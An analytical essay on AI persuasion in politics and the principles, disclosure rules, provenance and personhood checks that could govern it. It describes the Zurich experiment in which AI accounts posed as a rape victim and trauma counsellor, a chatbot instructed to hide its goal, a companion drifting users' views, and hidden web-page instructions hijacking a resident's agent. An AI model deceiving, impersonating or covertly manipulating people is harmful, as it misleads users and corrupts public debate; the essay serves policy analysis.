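Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People there state an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. The forum's rules banned AI-generated comments.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, describes three kinds of reply. In one, the model received only the post. In another, it also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had inferred from their last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software wrote 16 drafts of each comment, another model selected one, and a researcher checked it for harmful content. The accounts commented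 on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only 478 because the researchers dropped posts that users later deleted.

| Reply written by | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with personal details | 18% |
| AI with the post only | 17% |
| AI trained on winning comments | 9% |
| Ordinary users | 3% |

The researchers concluded that their AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, and that its performance was approaching thresholds that experts link to existential risk. The first claim is weakly supported, and the second goes far beyond the evidence. The researchers did not randomly assign any posts to human writers. They compared the best of 16 AI drafts with whatever users happened to write, and they lost more than half of their sample to deletions. A delta also records only what someone said in public on one day. Profiling users, the most intrusive part of the design, made no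 detectable difference. The study provides better evidence that AI accounts can blend in, because the researchers reported that no user had raised the suspicion that AI was writing the comments.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Some accounts had claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were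 talking to people.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the project, saying it yielded important insights at minimal risk. Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee. They eventually promised not to publish the results and stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The moderators pointed to a less harmful method that OpenAI had used, which was to test its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on its members.

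### Where the tests disagree

The table applies each test to the Zurich experiment and three invented cases. The disclosed chatbot tells voters it is an AI working for a campaign and makes only true claims. The undisclosed one makes the same claims but lets voters assume they are talking to another voter. The AI friend is a companion whose conversations gradually become political.

| Test | Disclosed chatbot | Undisclosed chatbot | AI friend | Zurich experiment |
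|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Acceptable | Probably wrong | Wrong if someone planned it | Wrong |
| Bypassed reasoning | Acceptable | Acceptable | Probably wrong | Wrong where invented lives did the persuading |
| Informed and free choice | Acceptable if it omits nothing decisive | Wrong | Wrong if it conceals a purpose | Wrong |
| Cognitive autonomy | Acceptable | Doubtful | Wrong if users would reject the result on reflection | Doubtful |
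| Unequal influence | Wrong if money gives it far greater reach | Same | Wrong if many such friends favour one side | Little objection |
| Domination | Wrong if one firm controls access to good models | Same | Wrong if its owner can redirect it unchecked | Little objection |

Because the two chatbots give voters identical reasons, a test based on reasoning cannot distinguish them, but a test based on information can, since voters would want to know that a campaign was speaking. Disclosure may not make the chatbot less persuasive, though. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which an AI argued with people about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI saw little point in trying to persuade it. They argued back less and changed their minds more than participants who believed they were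 talking to a person. If the same is true in politics, a drafter should justify disclosure by what speakers owe their listeners, not by promising that it will reduce the chatbot's influence.

The tests give different results for the AI friend because only some of them require intention. Perhaps nobody planned for the user's views to drift, and the companion learned that users stay longer when it shares their indignation. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, which requires intention, nobody manipulated the user, even though the user's views may have changed just as much as if somebody had. A principle limited to deliberate manipulation would not cover this case, so a drafter who wants to cover it has to require companies to look for drift and correct it.

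The accounts in the Zurich case argued about assorted topics on behalf of no party, so there is little to object to under the tests of equality and domination. Under the other tests, some comments were worse than others. Someone who asked for arguments about teachers' pay and received a good one got much of what they came for, even though the researchers broke the forum's rules and experimented on that person without consent. Posing as a rape victim was worse, because readers treat personal testimony as evidence and this testimony was invented.

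The disclosed chatbot passes most of the tests, but it can still fail the test of equal influence if one side can afford far more conversations. Making the chatbot more honest would not fix that inequality. A drafter would have to limit spending or give the other side a way to reach the same voters.

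## Finding principles that different parties can accept

The tests of wrongness give different answers about an AI companion whose conversations drift into politics, but posing as a rape victim to win an argument is wrong under most of them. People who never agree on which test is correct may still accept the same principle. Drafters need this broad support because a principle based on one party's philosophy may be dropped when the government changes.

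### Two ways to agree without sharing a philosophy

One way to find principles that different parties can accept is to look for what the American philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he assumed that citizens of a free country will always hold different religious and moral views. They can still support the same political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own view. For example, a Christian may support a rule against AI agents posing as voters because lying is a sin. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on wellbeing, may support it because fake public support leads to bad decisions. A libertarian may support it because tricking people takes away their free choice.

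Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. His example was Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, who tolerated each other only while neither could win. Two campaigns that avoid fake accounts because each fears retaliation have this kind of truce, which ends when one of them gets much better software. If both also believe that voters deserve to know who is speaking, the rule against fake accounts is more likely to last. A drafter can ask each party whether it would keep the rule if its opponents could not retaliate.

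Rawls sought agreement only among people with "reasonable" views, roughly those willing to offer fair terms to people who disagree with them. Critics object that this leaves out the hardest cases. A party that regards its opponents as traitors is not reasonable in this sense, and may be the most likely to run fake accounts.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described another way to reach agreement in a 1995 article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. People often agree on what to do in a particular case, and on a modest reason for it, while disagreeing about any deeper theory. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin saw this happen in the 1970s on an American commission on research ethics. Its members mostly agreed about which experiments were acceptable but disagreed when they explained why.

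A drafter who follows Sunstein starts with cases, such as a letter sent in a dead person's name, or a website tool that reverses the meaning of a user's message. The drafter then writes the narrowest principle that covers the verdicts the parties agree on. This is quick, and nobody has to defend a worldview. But agreement on old cases gives limited guidance on the new ones that AI agents keep producing. It therefore makes sense to use cases to find the wording and Rawls's question about retaliation to judge whether the agreement will last.

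### When agreed words hide disagreement

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher of technology Brent Mittelstadt warned against celebrating agreement on AI principles too early. Dozens of organisations had by then issued such principles, and many of the lists resembled the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that principles work in medicine because doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and have long-standing professional norms, tested ways of applying the principles, and legal accountability. AI developers have much less of this, so people who want incompatible things can endorse the same principle, such as "fairness".

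Sometimes the vagueness is deliberate. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, has drawn up a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In the official commentary, the Council explains that the drafters kept the treaty's principles very general so that states could apply them flexibly. It also acknowledges that "democratic institutions and processes", which one of the treaty's main articles protects, has no commonly agreed definition.

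Vague wording lets governments sign now and settle the details later, and it gives their critics at home a text to quote. But it does harm when the parties believe they have settled something they haven't.

An easy way to check whether parties agree on a principle is to ask them to judge a concrete case. Suppose a resident dictates three angry sentences about a bus route. Her AI assistant turns them into a polished two-page letter to the council and adds two arguments she had not thought of. She reads the letter, agrees with it and sends it under her own name without mentioning the AI. Two parties that both support "transparency about AI-generated political content" may well disagree about this letter. One may think there is nothing to disclose because she approved every word, while the other may think the council should know that AI supplied some of the arguments.

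Each party should write down its verdict before hearing the others, and one case is not enough. Two parties that answered yes or no at random would agree on a single case half the time. They would agree on all of five cases only

0.5⁵ ≈ 3% of the time.

The cases should also be difficult, because nearly everyone condemns easy ones such as letters sent in the names of dead people. Swapping the sides in a case also helps. A party that condemns a chatbot working for its opponents but excuses an identical one working for itself does not accept the principle. Where the parties' verdicts differ, the drafter can narrow the wording until they match, or keep the wording and record the disagreement beside it.

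### Comparing the published texts

The Council of Europe's treaty would bind the states that ratify it, but it had not entered into force as of June 2026. The other European texts in this comparison are advisory. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, set out eight principles for digital technology in elections in 2020. Its *Interpretative Declaration of the Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters* (2024) added AI. *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a draft resolution prepared by a committee of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members are national parliamentarians. Two sets of principles have a wider reach. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI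 principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024.

**Disclosure.** The treaty has weaker wording on disclosure than the advisory texts. States must "seek to ensure", "as appropriate for the context", that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. The Venice Commission dropped both qualifications in 2024, so voters should be told whenever they interact with AI in an election. The OECD principles also cover awareness of interactions with AI. The European Union now has binding duties of this kind, which took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*

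None of the clauses on interaction clearly covers the bus letter, because the official who reads it is dealing with a resident rather than an AI system. The treaty also requires "adequate" transparency, including ways to identify AI-generated content. This requirement could cover the letter, but each state decides what is adequate.

The Venice Commission would prohibit and punish political deepfakes, which it defines broadly as deceptive AI-generated content distributed to influence an election. That could include a written post by an invented nurse. The Council of Europe's AI treaty contains no such ban. It requires measures that seek to protect people's "ability to freely form opinions", and the Council's commentary adds that this leaves existing standards on free expression unchanged, including those on political advertising. A committee of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly goes further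 than the treaty and suggests mandatory fact-checking and watermarking on social media. A party that distrusts official fact-checkers could accept the treaty but reject the committee's proposal.

Influence that doesn't involve lying is harder to classify. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026), a draft that went to governments in March, treats assistants that mirror a user's beliefs and products that use past conversations to shape later ones as risks to free expression, which includes the freedom to hold opinions. If states read the treaty in the same way, it could cover an AI friend that drifts politically without anyone having planned it.

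**Equal voice.** The treaty protects "fair access to and participation in public debate" but does not define "fair". The Venice Commission is more specific, recommending a minimum level of access to privately owned online media, public information about who pays for political advertisements, and possible limits on parties' digital advertising. American parties would find spending limits hard to accept because the US Supreme Court has treated most limits on campaign spending as limits on speech since 1976. They could still accept "equal voice" if it meant an equal right to speak.

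The Venice Commission's position has also developed. In 2020, it suggested that countries might ban paid political advertising on social media, and it supported a right to anonymity online. In 2024, it wrote of banning "certain forms" of such advertising, particularly where campaigns use AI to target voters or send messages in bulk. It also thought that a ban on anonymous campaigning by parties and candidates could be justified. The two positions on anonymity are consistent if citizens may stay anonymous and campaigns may not. But this distinction doesn't settle whether a volunteer may stay anonymous when she posts a campaign's AI-written messages from her own account, because she is both a citizen and part of the campaign.

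**Human decision.** The treaty requires oversight of AI and a way to challenge decisions that rely on it, but it does not require a person to make those decisions. The Venice Commission opposes decisions "based solely on automated processing" when they significantly affect someone. Its rule on removing people from the electoral register allows exceptions if the person consents or a law provides suitable safeguards. UNESCO's recommendation allows people to hand over control in limited contexts, provided that they remain responsible. These texts leave open what counts as a human decision. For example, processing is not solely automated if an official approves 400 of an agent's recommendations in an afternoon, even though she can hardly be said to have decided each case.

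Nearly every text includes accountability, but few specify who must answer for what. The treaty requires states to ensure "accountability and responsibility" for harm to rights and democracy. The Venice Commission wants specific rules to settle who is accountable for an AI system's decisions, acknowledging that the principle alone does not. The committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly names developers, providers and social media platforms, but not the campaign or lobbyist that instructed the agent, although that is often the party that chose to deceive.

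The treaty's exceptions matter as much as its principles. It excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still comply with international law and respect the state's own democratic institutions. If an intelligence agency ran false personas among another country's voters and called this a security operation, the treaty's wording would protect the agency's own democracy more clearly than the other country's. States can also choose whether to apply the principles directly to private companies or deal with the risks by "other appropriate measures".

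The European Commission, the EU's executive, plans to seek agreement through voluntary commitments. Its *Targeted stakeholder consultation* (2026) sought views until 14 May on guidance for "fair, transparent, human-centred and responsible" use of AI in elections. The Commission wants political parties and others to make pledges based on that guidance. It began with an invitation-only meeting for online platforms, according to Bertuzzi's *Digital platforms called to chip in on EU pledges on AI usage* (2026).

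No party would oppose those four adjectives. The difficulty starts when a pledge requires a party to give something up, such as a network of volunteers who post AI-written messages. Members of a European Parliament committee want binding tools instead, according to the Parliament's *Special committee adopts proposals to improve the European Democracy Shield* (2026). Large platforms already have separate election guidelines, and in November 2026 the European Commission opened a consultation on updating them (*Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*).

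### Two sets of principles from researchers

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, propose four principles for AI that supports public discussion. People should remain able to make choices without being manipulated (agency). Platforms should help opponents engage civilly (respect). Everyone should have an equal opportunity to contribute, and no person, bot or elite group should dominate (equality). AI should help citizens take part, not do their political work for them (augmentation).

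Enríquez and colleagues deliberately leave transparency and accountability out of their four principles. They argue that a manipulative system could be completely open about how it works, and that accountability enforces commitments without specifying what they should be. Both points are correct, but neither justifies their claim that the four principles are sufficient. The principles suit a platform whose organiser wants a good discussion, but a council that receives fifty objections first needs to know whether fifty people sent them.

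Vică, Voinea and colleagues offer three criteria that fit that situation better: authenticity (someone takes responsibility for the speech), non-domination and verifiability. Parties that want to protect dissidents may accept verifiability only if the public learns that a real person is speaking but does not learn her name.

Respect is probably the hardest of these principles to agree on. Enríquez and colleagues suggest that platforms flag offensive language and offer alternative wording, without suppressing disagreement. Suppose a tenant writes that her landlord is a thief, and the software suggests "I have concerns about my deposit" instead. A landlords' association might find this more polite, but a tenants' union might object that the software has removed her accusation. The parties could leave respect out of a general agreement and let each forum choose its own rules.

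### Six candidate principles

| Principle | Where support comes from | Where readings part |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Council of Europe treaty, Venice Commission, OECD, UNESCO | Whether it covers text that a person approved and sent |
| No deception | Venice Commission, Enríquez and colleagues | Who decides what is false, and whether a false persona may make true claims |
| Even-handedness | Venice Commission, for access to media | Whether private assistants owe it, and whether tiny parties get equal treatment |
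| Equal voice | Council of Europe treaty, Venice Commission, Enríquez and colleagues, Vică and colleagues | Whether it means an equal right to speak or limits on money and numbers of agents |
| Human decision | UNESCO, Venice Commission, Enríquez and colleagues | Whether approving a recommendation counts as deciding |
| Accountability | Council of Europe treaty, Venice Commission, Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's committee, OECD, UNESCO, Vică and colleagues | Whether the developer, the operator or the principal answers for harm |

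A long list of supporters for a principle can be misleading. Accountability has the most support partly because it leaves the most undecided. Even-handedness has the least support in these texts because most of them focus more on states and elections than on the AI assistants that voters consult. AI companies, however, have written their own rules on even-handedness.

The best starting point may be a principle narrower than any in the table: "Nobody may use AI to invent a person who takes part in politics." This would prohibit the Zurich researchers' false trauma counsellor and the forty fake neighbours who oppose a tram. It would not prohibit the bus letter or require an official to judge whether a political claim is true. It would need an exception for fiction and obvious satire. Parties that cannot agree on a general ban on deception could still accept this narrower one.

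### Agreement with governments that are not democracies

An agreement limited to democracies would leave out some of the governments whose foreign influence worries them most. Governments of many kinds have already accepted general AI principles. All 193 of UNESCO's member states at the time, including China and Russia, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics. But the recommendation opposes using AI for mass surveillance, which China practises on a very large scale, so adoption shows little about how governments will behave.

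Human control is the most recent point of agreement. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the Chinese account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Trump said that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*

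Requiring human control would rule out very little political influence by AI. A network of fake voters would meet the requirement if a government employee approved every post. The two countries also differ on which humans should be in charge. In a democracy, voters can remove the people who control the AI, but control by the party in a one-party state would also meet the requirement.

Authoritarian governments could probably accept disclosure, because labels on AI-generated content help censors as well as readers. China has required such labels since September 2025. These governments could also accept accountability if it meant that companies answered to the state. A government that forbids organised opposition could not accept equal voice or even-handedness between parties unless those terms were redefined.

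Democratic and authoritarian governments might both accept a ban on secretly posing as another country's citizens, because both object to foreign interference. But an authoritarian government might also count foreign journalism or support for dissidents as interference, so an agreement would have to ban false identities while allowing open criticism. Even then, it would be a truce in Rawls's sense, and would last only if each side could detect the other's violations and respond.

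### What the public accepts

Political parties and governments might agree on principles that voters dislike. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested how people judge contact from a political campaign. The researchers recruited 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom through an online survey platform in February and March 2026. Participants named an issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to talk. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an AI chatbot would hold the conversation, and whether its aim was to inform or to persuade.

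The published averages and effects imply roughly these ratings of how acceptable the contact was, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Person, to inform | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Person, to persuade | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| AI, to inform | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| AI, to persuade | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Only a person offering information scored above the midpoint of 4 for acceptability. People found an AI offering information about as unacceptable as a person openly trying to change their minds. Using AI also worsened opinions of the organisation behind the campaign, by 0.55 points in the US and 0.48 in the UK, and made people more inclined to avoid campaign contact in future.

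People seem to object to AI for different reasons than they object to persuasion. An intention to persuade increased people's sense of a threat to their freedom by 0.87 points in the US and 0.79 in the UK, while AI increased it by only 0.19 and 0.27. In an analysis not planned in advance, AI did more than persuasion to make people think campaigns should not operate this way. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that people regard a machine as the wrong kind of participant in political conversation.

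The researchers did not find the especially strong reaction to persuasion by AI that they had expected. In the UK, several of the combined effects were smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. A civic group that uses a chatbot to explain a ballot paper therefore cannot assume that its good intentions will protect it from people's dislike of AI.

These results complicate the case for disclosure. A campaign chatbot that identifies itself and tells the truth meets most of the philosophical tests, yet many people still dislike it. Disclosure respects their wish to know, but it also lowers goodwill toward the campaign by about half a point, so campaigns have a reason to hide the AI. Public disapproval may not deter them from deceiving people either. In an earlier study of 7,635 Americans, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Alexander Wuttke found that people objected most to deceptive uses of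 AI in campaigns, but the parties responsible lost little support. A principle that relies on voters to punish offenders is therefore likely to fail.

An October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of American adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties. About a fifth had used AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, or planned to. Some people evidently welcome an assistant they consult themselves but resent one a campaign sends them, so surveys should ask about the two separately.

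### The limits of asking about unfamiliar practices

Most people have never had a campaign's chatbot contact them, so when a survey asks about it, many form an opinion on the spot. Some may picture a patient explainer and others a scam call. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, participants read a description but had no conversation. AI lowered their opinion of the campaign but made no clear difference to their willingness to take part, which was already low (3.6 in the US and 3.8 in the UK) and had limited room to fall. How people would react to a real conversation remains unknown.

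The experiment also covered only campaigns that opposed participants on an issue that mattered greatly to them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the dislike of persuasion to be weaker on less important issues. They leave open whether people would object as much to a chatbot from their own side. If they would object less, support for a ban could depend on who seemed to benefit from the technology. Giving half the respondents a version in which their own party runs the chatbot would test this.

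Averages can also obscure who a practice would help. In the UK, participants who usually avoid political conversations responded more favourably to AI contact, relative to human contact, than other participants did. A ban that satisfied the majority could deprive people who avoid such conversations of the kind they find easiest.

Drafters can get better answers by letting people try a practice before judging it, and by asking what they would give up to restrict it. For example, drafters could ask whether a council should reject AI-assisted letters if that meant hearing from fewer poor residents. Deliberative polls have already covered how chatbots should behave. Their organisers could also run one on campaign agents and repeat it after more voters have encountered them.

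## Making clear who is speaking and for whom

Most published principles call for disclosure, but a disclosure rule can require speakers to reveal that a machine is speaking, who is paying for or directing it, or that many messages come from one source. Each requirement addresses a different harm, so a drafter who asks only for "transparency" may get a rule that doesn't address the harm at issue.

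People who know that a machine is speaking won't mistake a story from an invented trauma counsellor for real testimony. If they also know who is paying, they can allow for the speaker's interests, and if they know that many messages come from the same source, they won't count one opinion many times.

Meeting one disclosure requirement doesn't meet the others. Suppose a gas company runs forty accounts and labels every post "AI-generated". Readers know that software wrote the posts, but they may assume that forty residents asked their AI assistants for help. Readers would know that one company was behind all the posts only if every post named it.

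### What labels do to persuasion

Labelling a text as AI-written informs readers, but it doesn't seem to make the text less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

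The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. The effect differed by 0.11 points between messages with the AI label and messages with no label (interval −1.73 to 1.96). About 95% of participants who saw the AI label believed it. Among those who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message and 31% thought an AI had.

The label described the AI as an "expert", which may have offset some distrust. Gallegos and colleagues also corrected factual errors in the messages and chose policies on which few people hold firm views. They acknowledge that their sample could have missed a small effect, which might still matter in a close election.

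*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested disclosure in live chatbot conversations with 1,500 British adults. The researchers presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting a policy, and the same chatbot argued for that policy each time. They varied only what else participants saw.

| Further disclosure | Shift in support, 0–100 scale |
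|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label plus the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label added little information, because at least 98% of participants in every group knew that they had been talking to an AI. The instructions, however, gave people new information by disclosing the position the chatbot would argue for, its method of persuasion, and an order to conceal its goal.

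Every group already knew that a campaign was involved, so naming the sponsor does not explain why persuasion fell by half. The drop came from the extra detail, perhaps mainly from the order to conceal the goal. A campaign that gave no such order would have less to fear from publishing its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices.

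Labels have a clearer effect on images. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated pictures. Every label they tested reduced belief in the post's claim. In their first experiment, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label barely changed whether people said they would share the post.

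These results are compatible with the ones for text. A photograph of an arrest is evidence that the arrest happened, unless software made the image. Learning who wrote an argument for importing cheaper medicines doesn't change how good the argument is. News articles fall in between, because readers rely on the author to report facts. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income. An AI label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by about 4% of the scale and reduced interest in the policy, but had no detectable effect on support for it.

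Warning people that a video is fake may not stop it from influencing them, even if they believe the warning. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found that deepfakes still influenced participants who knew the videos were fake.

Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled posts. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), participants who saw labels on AI-generated images more often believed misleading claims illustrated with human-made images. They also less often believed true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. A scheme that labels only some AI content could therefore make the unlabelled AI content look more trustworthy.

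### Why speakers owe disclosure anyway

Whether a label makes a message less persuasive is a poor test of a disclosure rule. A label that made people reject an accurate message about polling hours would do harm, and a label can be worth having even if it changes nobody's mind. A patient would want to know that her surgeon earns a commission on an implant, even if she would choose that implant anyway, because she should be the one to decide whether the commission matters. A voter has the same claim to know that a campaign's software is addressing her.

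Knowing whether they are talking to an AI also affects whether people have the conversation at all, how long they argue, and what they confide. Opinion scales don't record these choices. The experiments could not measure much of this because participants had agreed to take part, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two exchanges. In their earlier study, the two researchers found that people consider a campaign's chatbot less acceptable than a human campaigner. People who object to the chatbot can avoid it only if they know that it is a chatbot.

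The strongest practical objection to disclosure is that it penalises honest speakers. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which admitting to AI use consistently reduced trust in the person or organisation that admitted it. In the British experiment, publishing the chatbot's instructions also made participants consider the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it.

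Some speakers have a reason to accept that drawback. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, tested public health messages on 1,500 people and found that disclosing AI authorship up front reduced the information people retained by 17% but preserved the institution's credibility. A health agency has a reputation to protect for decades, unlike a front group that will dissolve after the referendum. Voluntary disclosure will therefore come mostly from speakers who were unlikely to deceive anyone. A mandatory rule needs some way to check the others, particularly because a chatbot's operator can misstate its purpose.

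### Watermarks and signed provenance

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's output. In text, for example, the software can slightly favour certain words after certain other words, so that a detector can later spot that these pairings appear unusually often. Rewording the text can remove the pattern. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) describes a trade-off in which making watermarks harder to remove tends to make the writing worse. Users of some freely available models can also delete the watermarking step from the code.

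Signed provenance is a record, attached to a file, of which tool made or edited the file. A cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has altered the record. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it. Because the record is attached to the file, it is lost when someone takes a screenshot of a picture or pastes text into a council's web form. A missing record therefore doesn't show that a person made the content.

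Platforms also lose or ignore these signals when nobody is trying to evade detection. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the files carried signals that free tools could read, but the platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 and X labelled 7 of 17. When the researchers downloaded the files again, most of the signals were gone, but those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools detect survived.

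Coverage was worse for real posts on sensitive subjects. Searching for terms such as "war" and "flood", Rijsbosch and colleagues found 43 deepfakes, 14 of which had a platform's AI label. This is a small sample of what the platforms recommended to new accounts, so we can't use it to estimate a labeling rate for any platform as a whole. Platforms could fix part of the problem by keeping the signals already in the files they receive. TikTok already writes its own labels into the files that users download.

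Even perfect labelling of AI-generated content would miss some deception. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues give the example of many AI-run accounts that only repost what real people have written. Labels would not flag these posts, because none of the content is AI-generated, even though the accounts falsely appear to be a crowd of real people.

### Identifiers for agents

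Websites often cannot distinguish an agent operating a person's browser from that person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends replacing this impersonation with explicit delegation, in which the agent presents a digital token that identifies both itself and the user who authorised it. A council could then record that a particular resident had authorised a particular agent to file an objection. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents also declare their purpose with every request to a website, and allows the user to remain anonymous.

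Anyone can falsify an unsigned declaration, so the proposal calls for cryptographic signatures. But a signature shows only who made the declaration, so a lobbyist's agent could correctly identify its software and still falsely give its purpose as "personal use".

A genuine identifier can also end up on a message its owner didn't want to send. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the "confused deputy" problem, in which hostile text leads an authorised agent to misuse its authority. For example, instructions hidden in a web page about a planning application might cause a resident's agent to support a scheme she opposes. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers can steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users.

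Identifiers are most useful for agents whose principals are willing to register them. Identifiers help a public body trace errors and confirm what a resident authorised. An operator with forty false personas will not register them as agents, so a forum that wants to exclude such personas needs a way for participants to show that they are real people.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

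Familiar checks are getting weaker. AI can solve the puzzles that websites use to block bots, and it can fake a selfie with a driving licence. Phone numbers and email addresses are too easy to acquire in bulk. Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential, which relies on two things that AI cannot do: turn up in person and break modern cryptography. It would work as follows:

1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that she is real and has not already received a credential.
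2. Her phone stores the credential.
3. When she joins a forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. The forum gives her an account under a pseudonym that works only there. It can detect an attempt to open a second account with the same credential, but it never learns her name.

She would have a different pseudonym on another forum. Even if the forums and the issuer pooled their records, they could not link her accounts to one another.

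The credential shows that a person enrolled, but not that she is the one writing. She might lend it to an agent, sell it or lose it to a thief, which is why the design includes expiry dates or regular checks. The limit of one credential per person also applies separately to each issuer. If a forum accepted five issuers, one person could open up to five accounts, and an operator who wanted forty would need the credentials of at least

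40 ÷ 5 = 8 people.

That is far harder than collecting forty email addresses, though not impossible for a well-funded campaign.

Proof of personhood can also exclude real people. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of internet users have no identity documents, that biometric checks such as iris scans create privacy risks, and that real-name rules endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They favour letting people post anonymously after verification. The personhood credential would allow this, but a dissident must still enrol with an issuer. If a government issues the only accepted credential, it could silence her by refusing to give her one.

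Accepting several issuers reduces this danger, especially if some rely on people vouching for one another instead of official papers. But each extra issuer lets a person open another account. Small subscription fees, which Schroeder and colleagues suggest to deter bots, require no documents. Adler and colleagues object that payments fall hardest on people with low incomes and do not stop the most profitable abuse.

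For most political forums, the fairest arrangement is probably to keep verification optional and use it mainly for counting support. A tenant without papers could still describe the damp in her building, and officials could investigate it. Only verified people would count toward a claim that 300 residents support her. However, the forum should not rank verified posts much higher, because that would make posts by people who can't verify themselves hard to find.

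### Detecting coordination without silencing people

Platforms can also look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, for example by repeatedly posting the same links within seconds of one another. This doesn't require users to submit documents. But agents can vary their timing and wording, and operators can train them to imitate a genuine grassroots campaign. Real campaigns also produce sudden bursts of similar posts. Schroeder and colleagues therefore expect detection to make deception more expensive but not to catch all of it.

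False alarms are a serious problem even with a good detector. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI agents run 1% of a platform's million accounts, and that a detector catches 95% of the agents but wrongly flags 2% of the people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| People | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| All accounts | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

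The share of flagged accounts that belong to people is

19,800 ÷ 29,300 ≈ 68%.

Automatic removal would silence about two people for every agent it removed, because the detector wrongly flags 2% of people and there are 99 times as many people as agents. To keep people below a tenth of the flagged accounts while catching as many agents, it could wrongly flag only about one person in a thousand.

The result depends heavily on how common agents are. If agents ran 30% of the accounts, people would run less than 5% of those the same detector flagged. A platform that publishes its detector's error rates should therefore publish its best estimate of how many accounts agents run, and how uncertain that estimate is.

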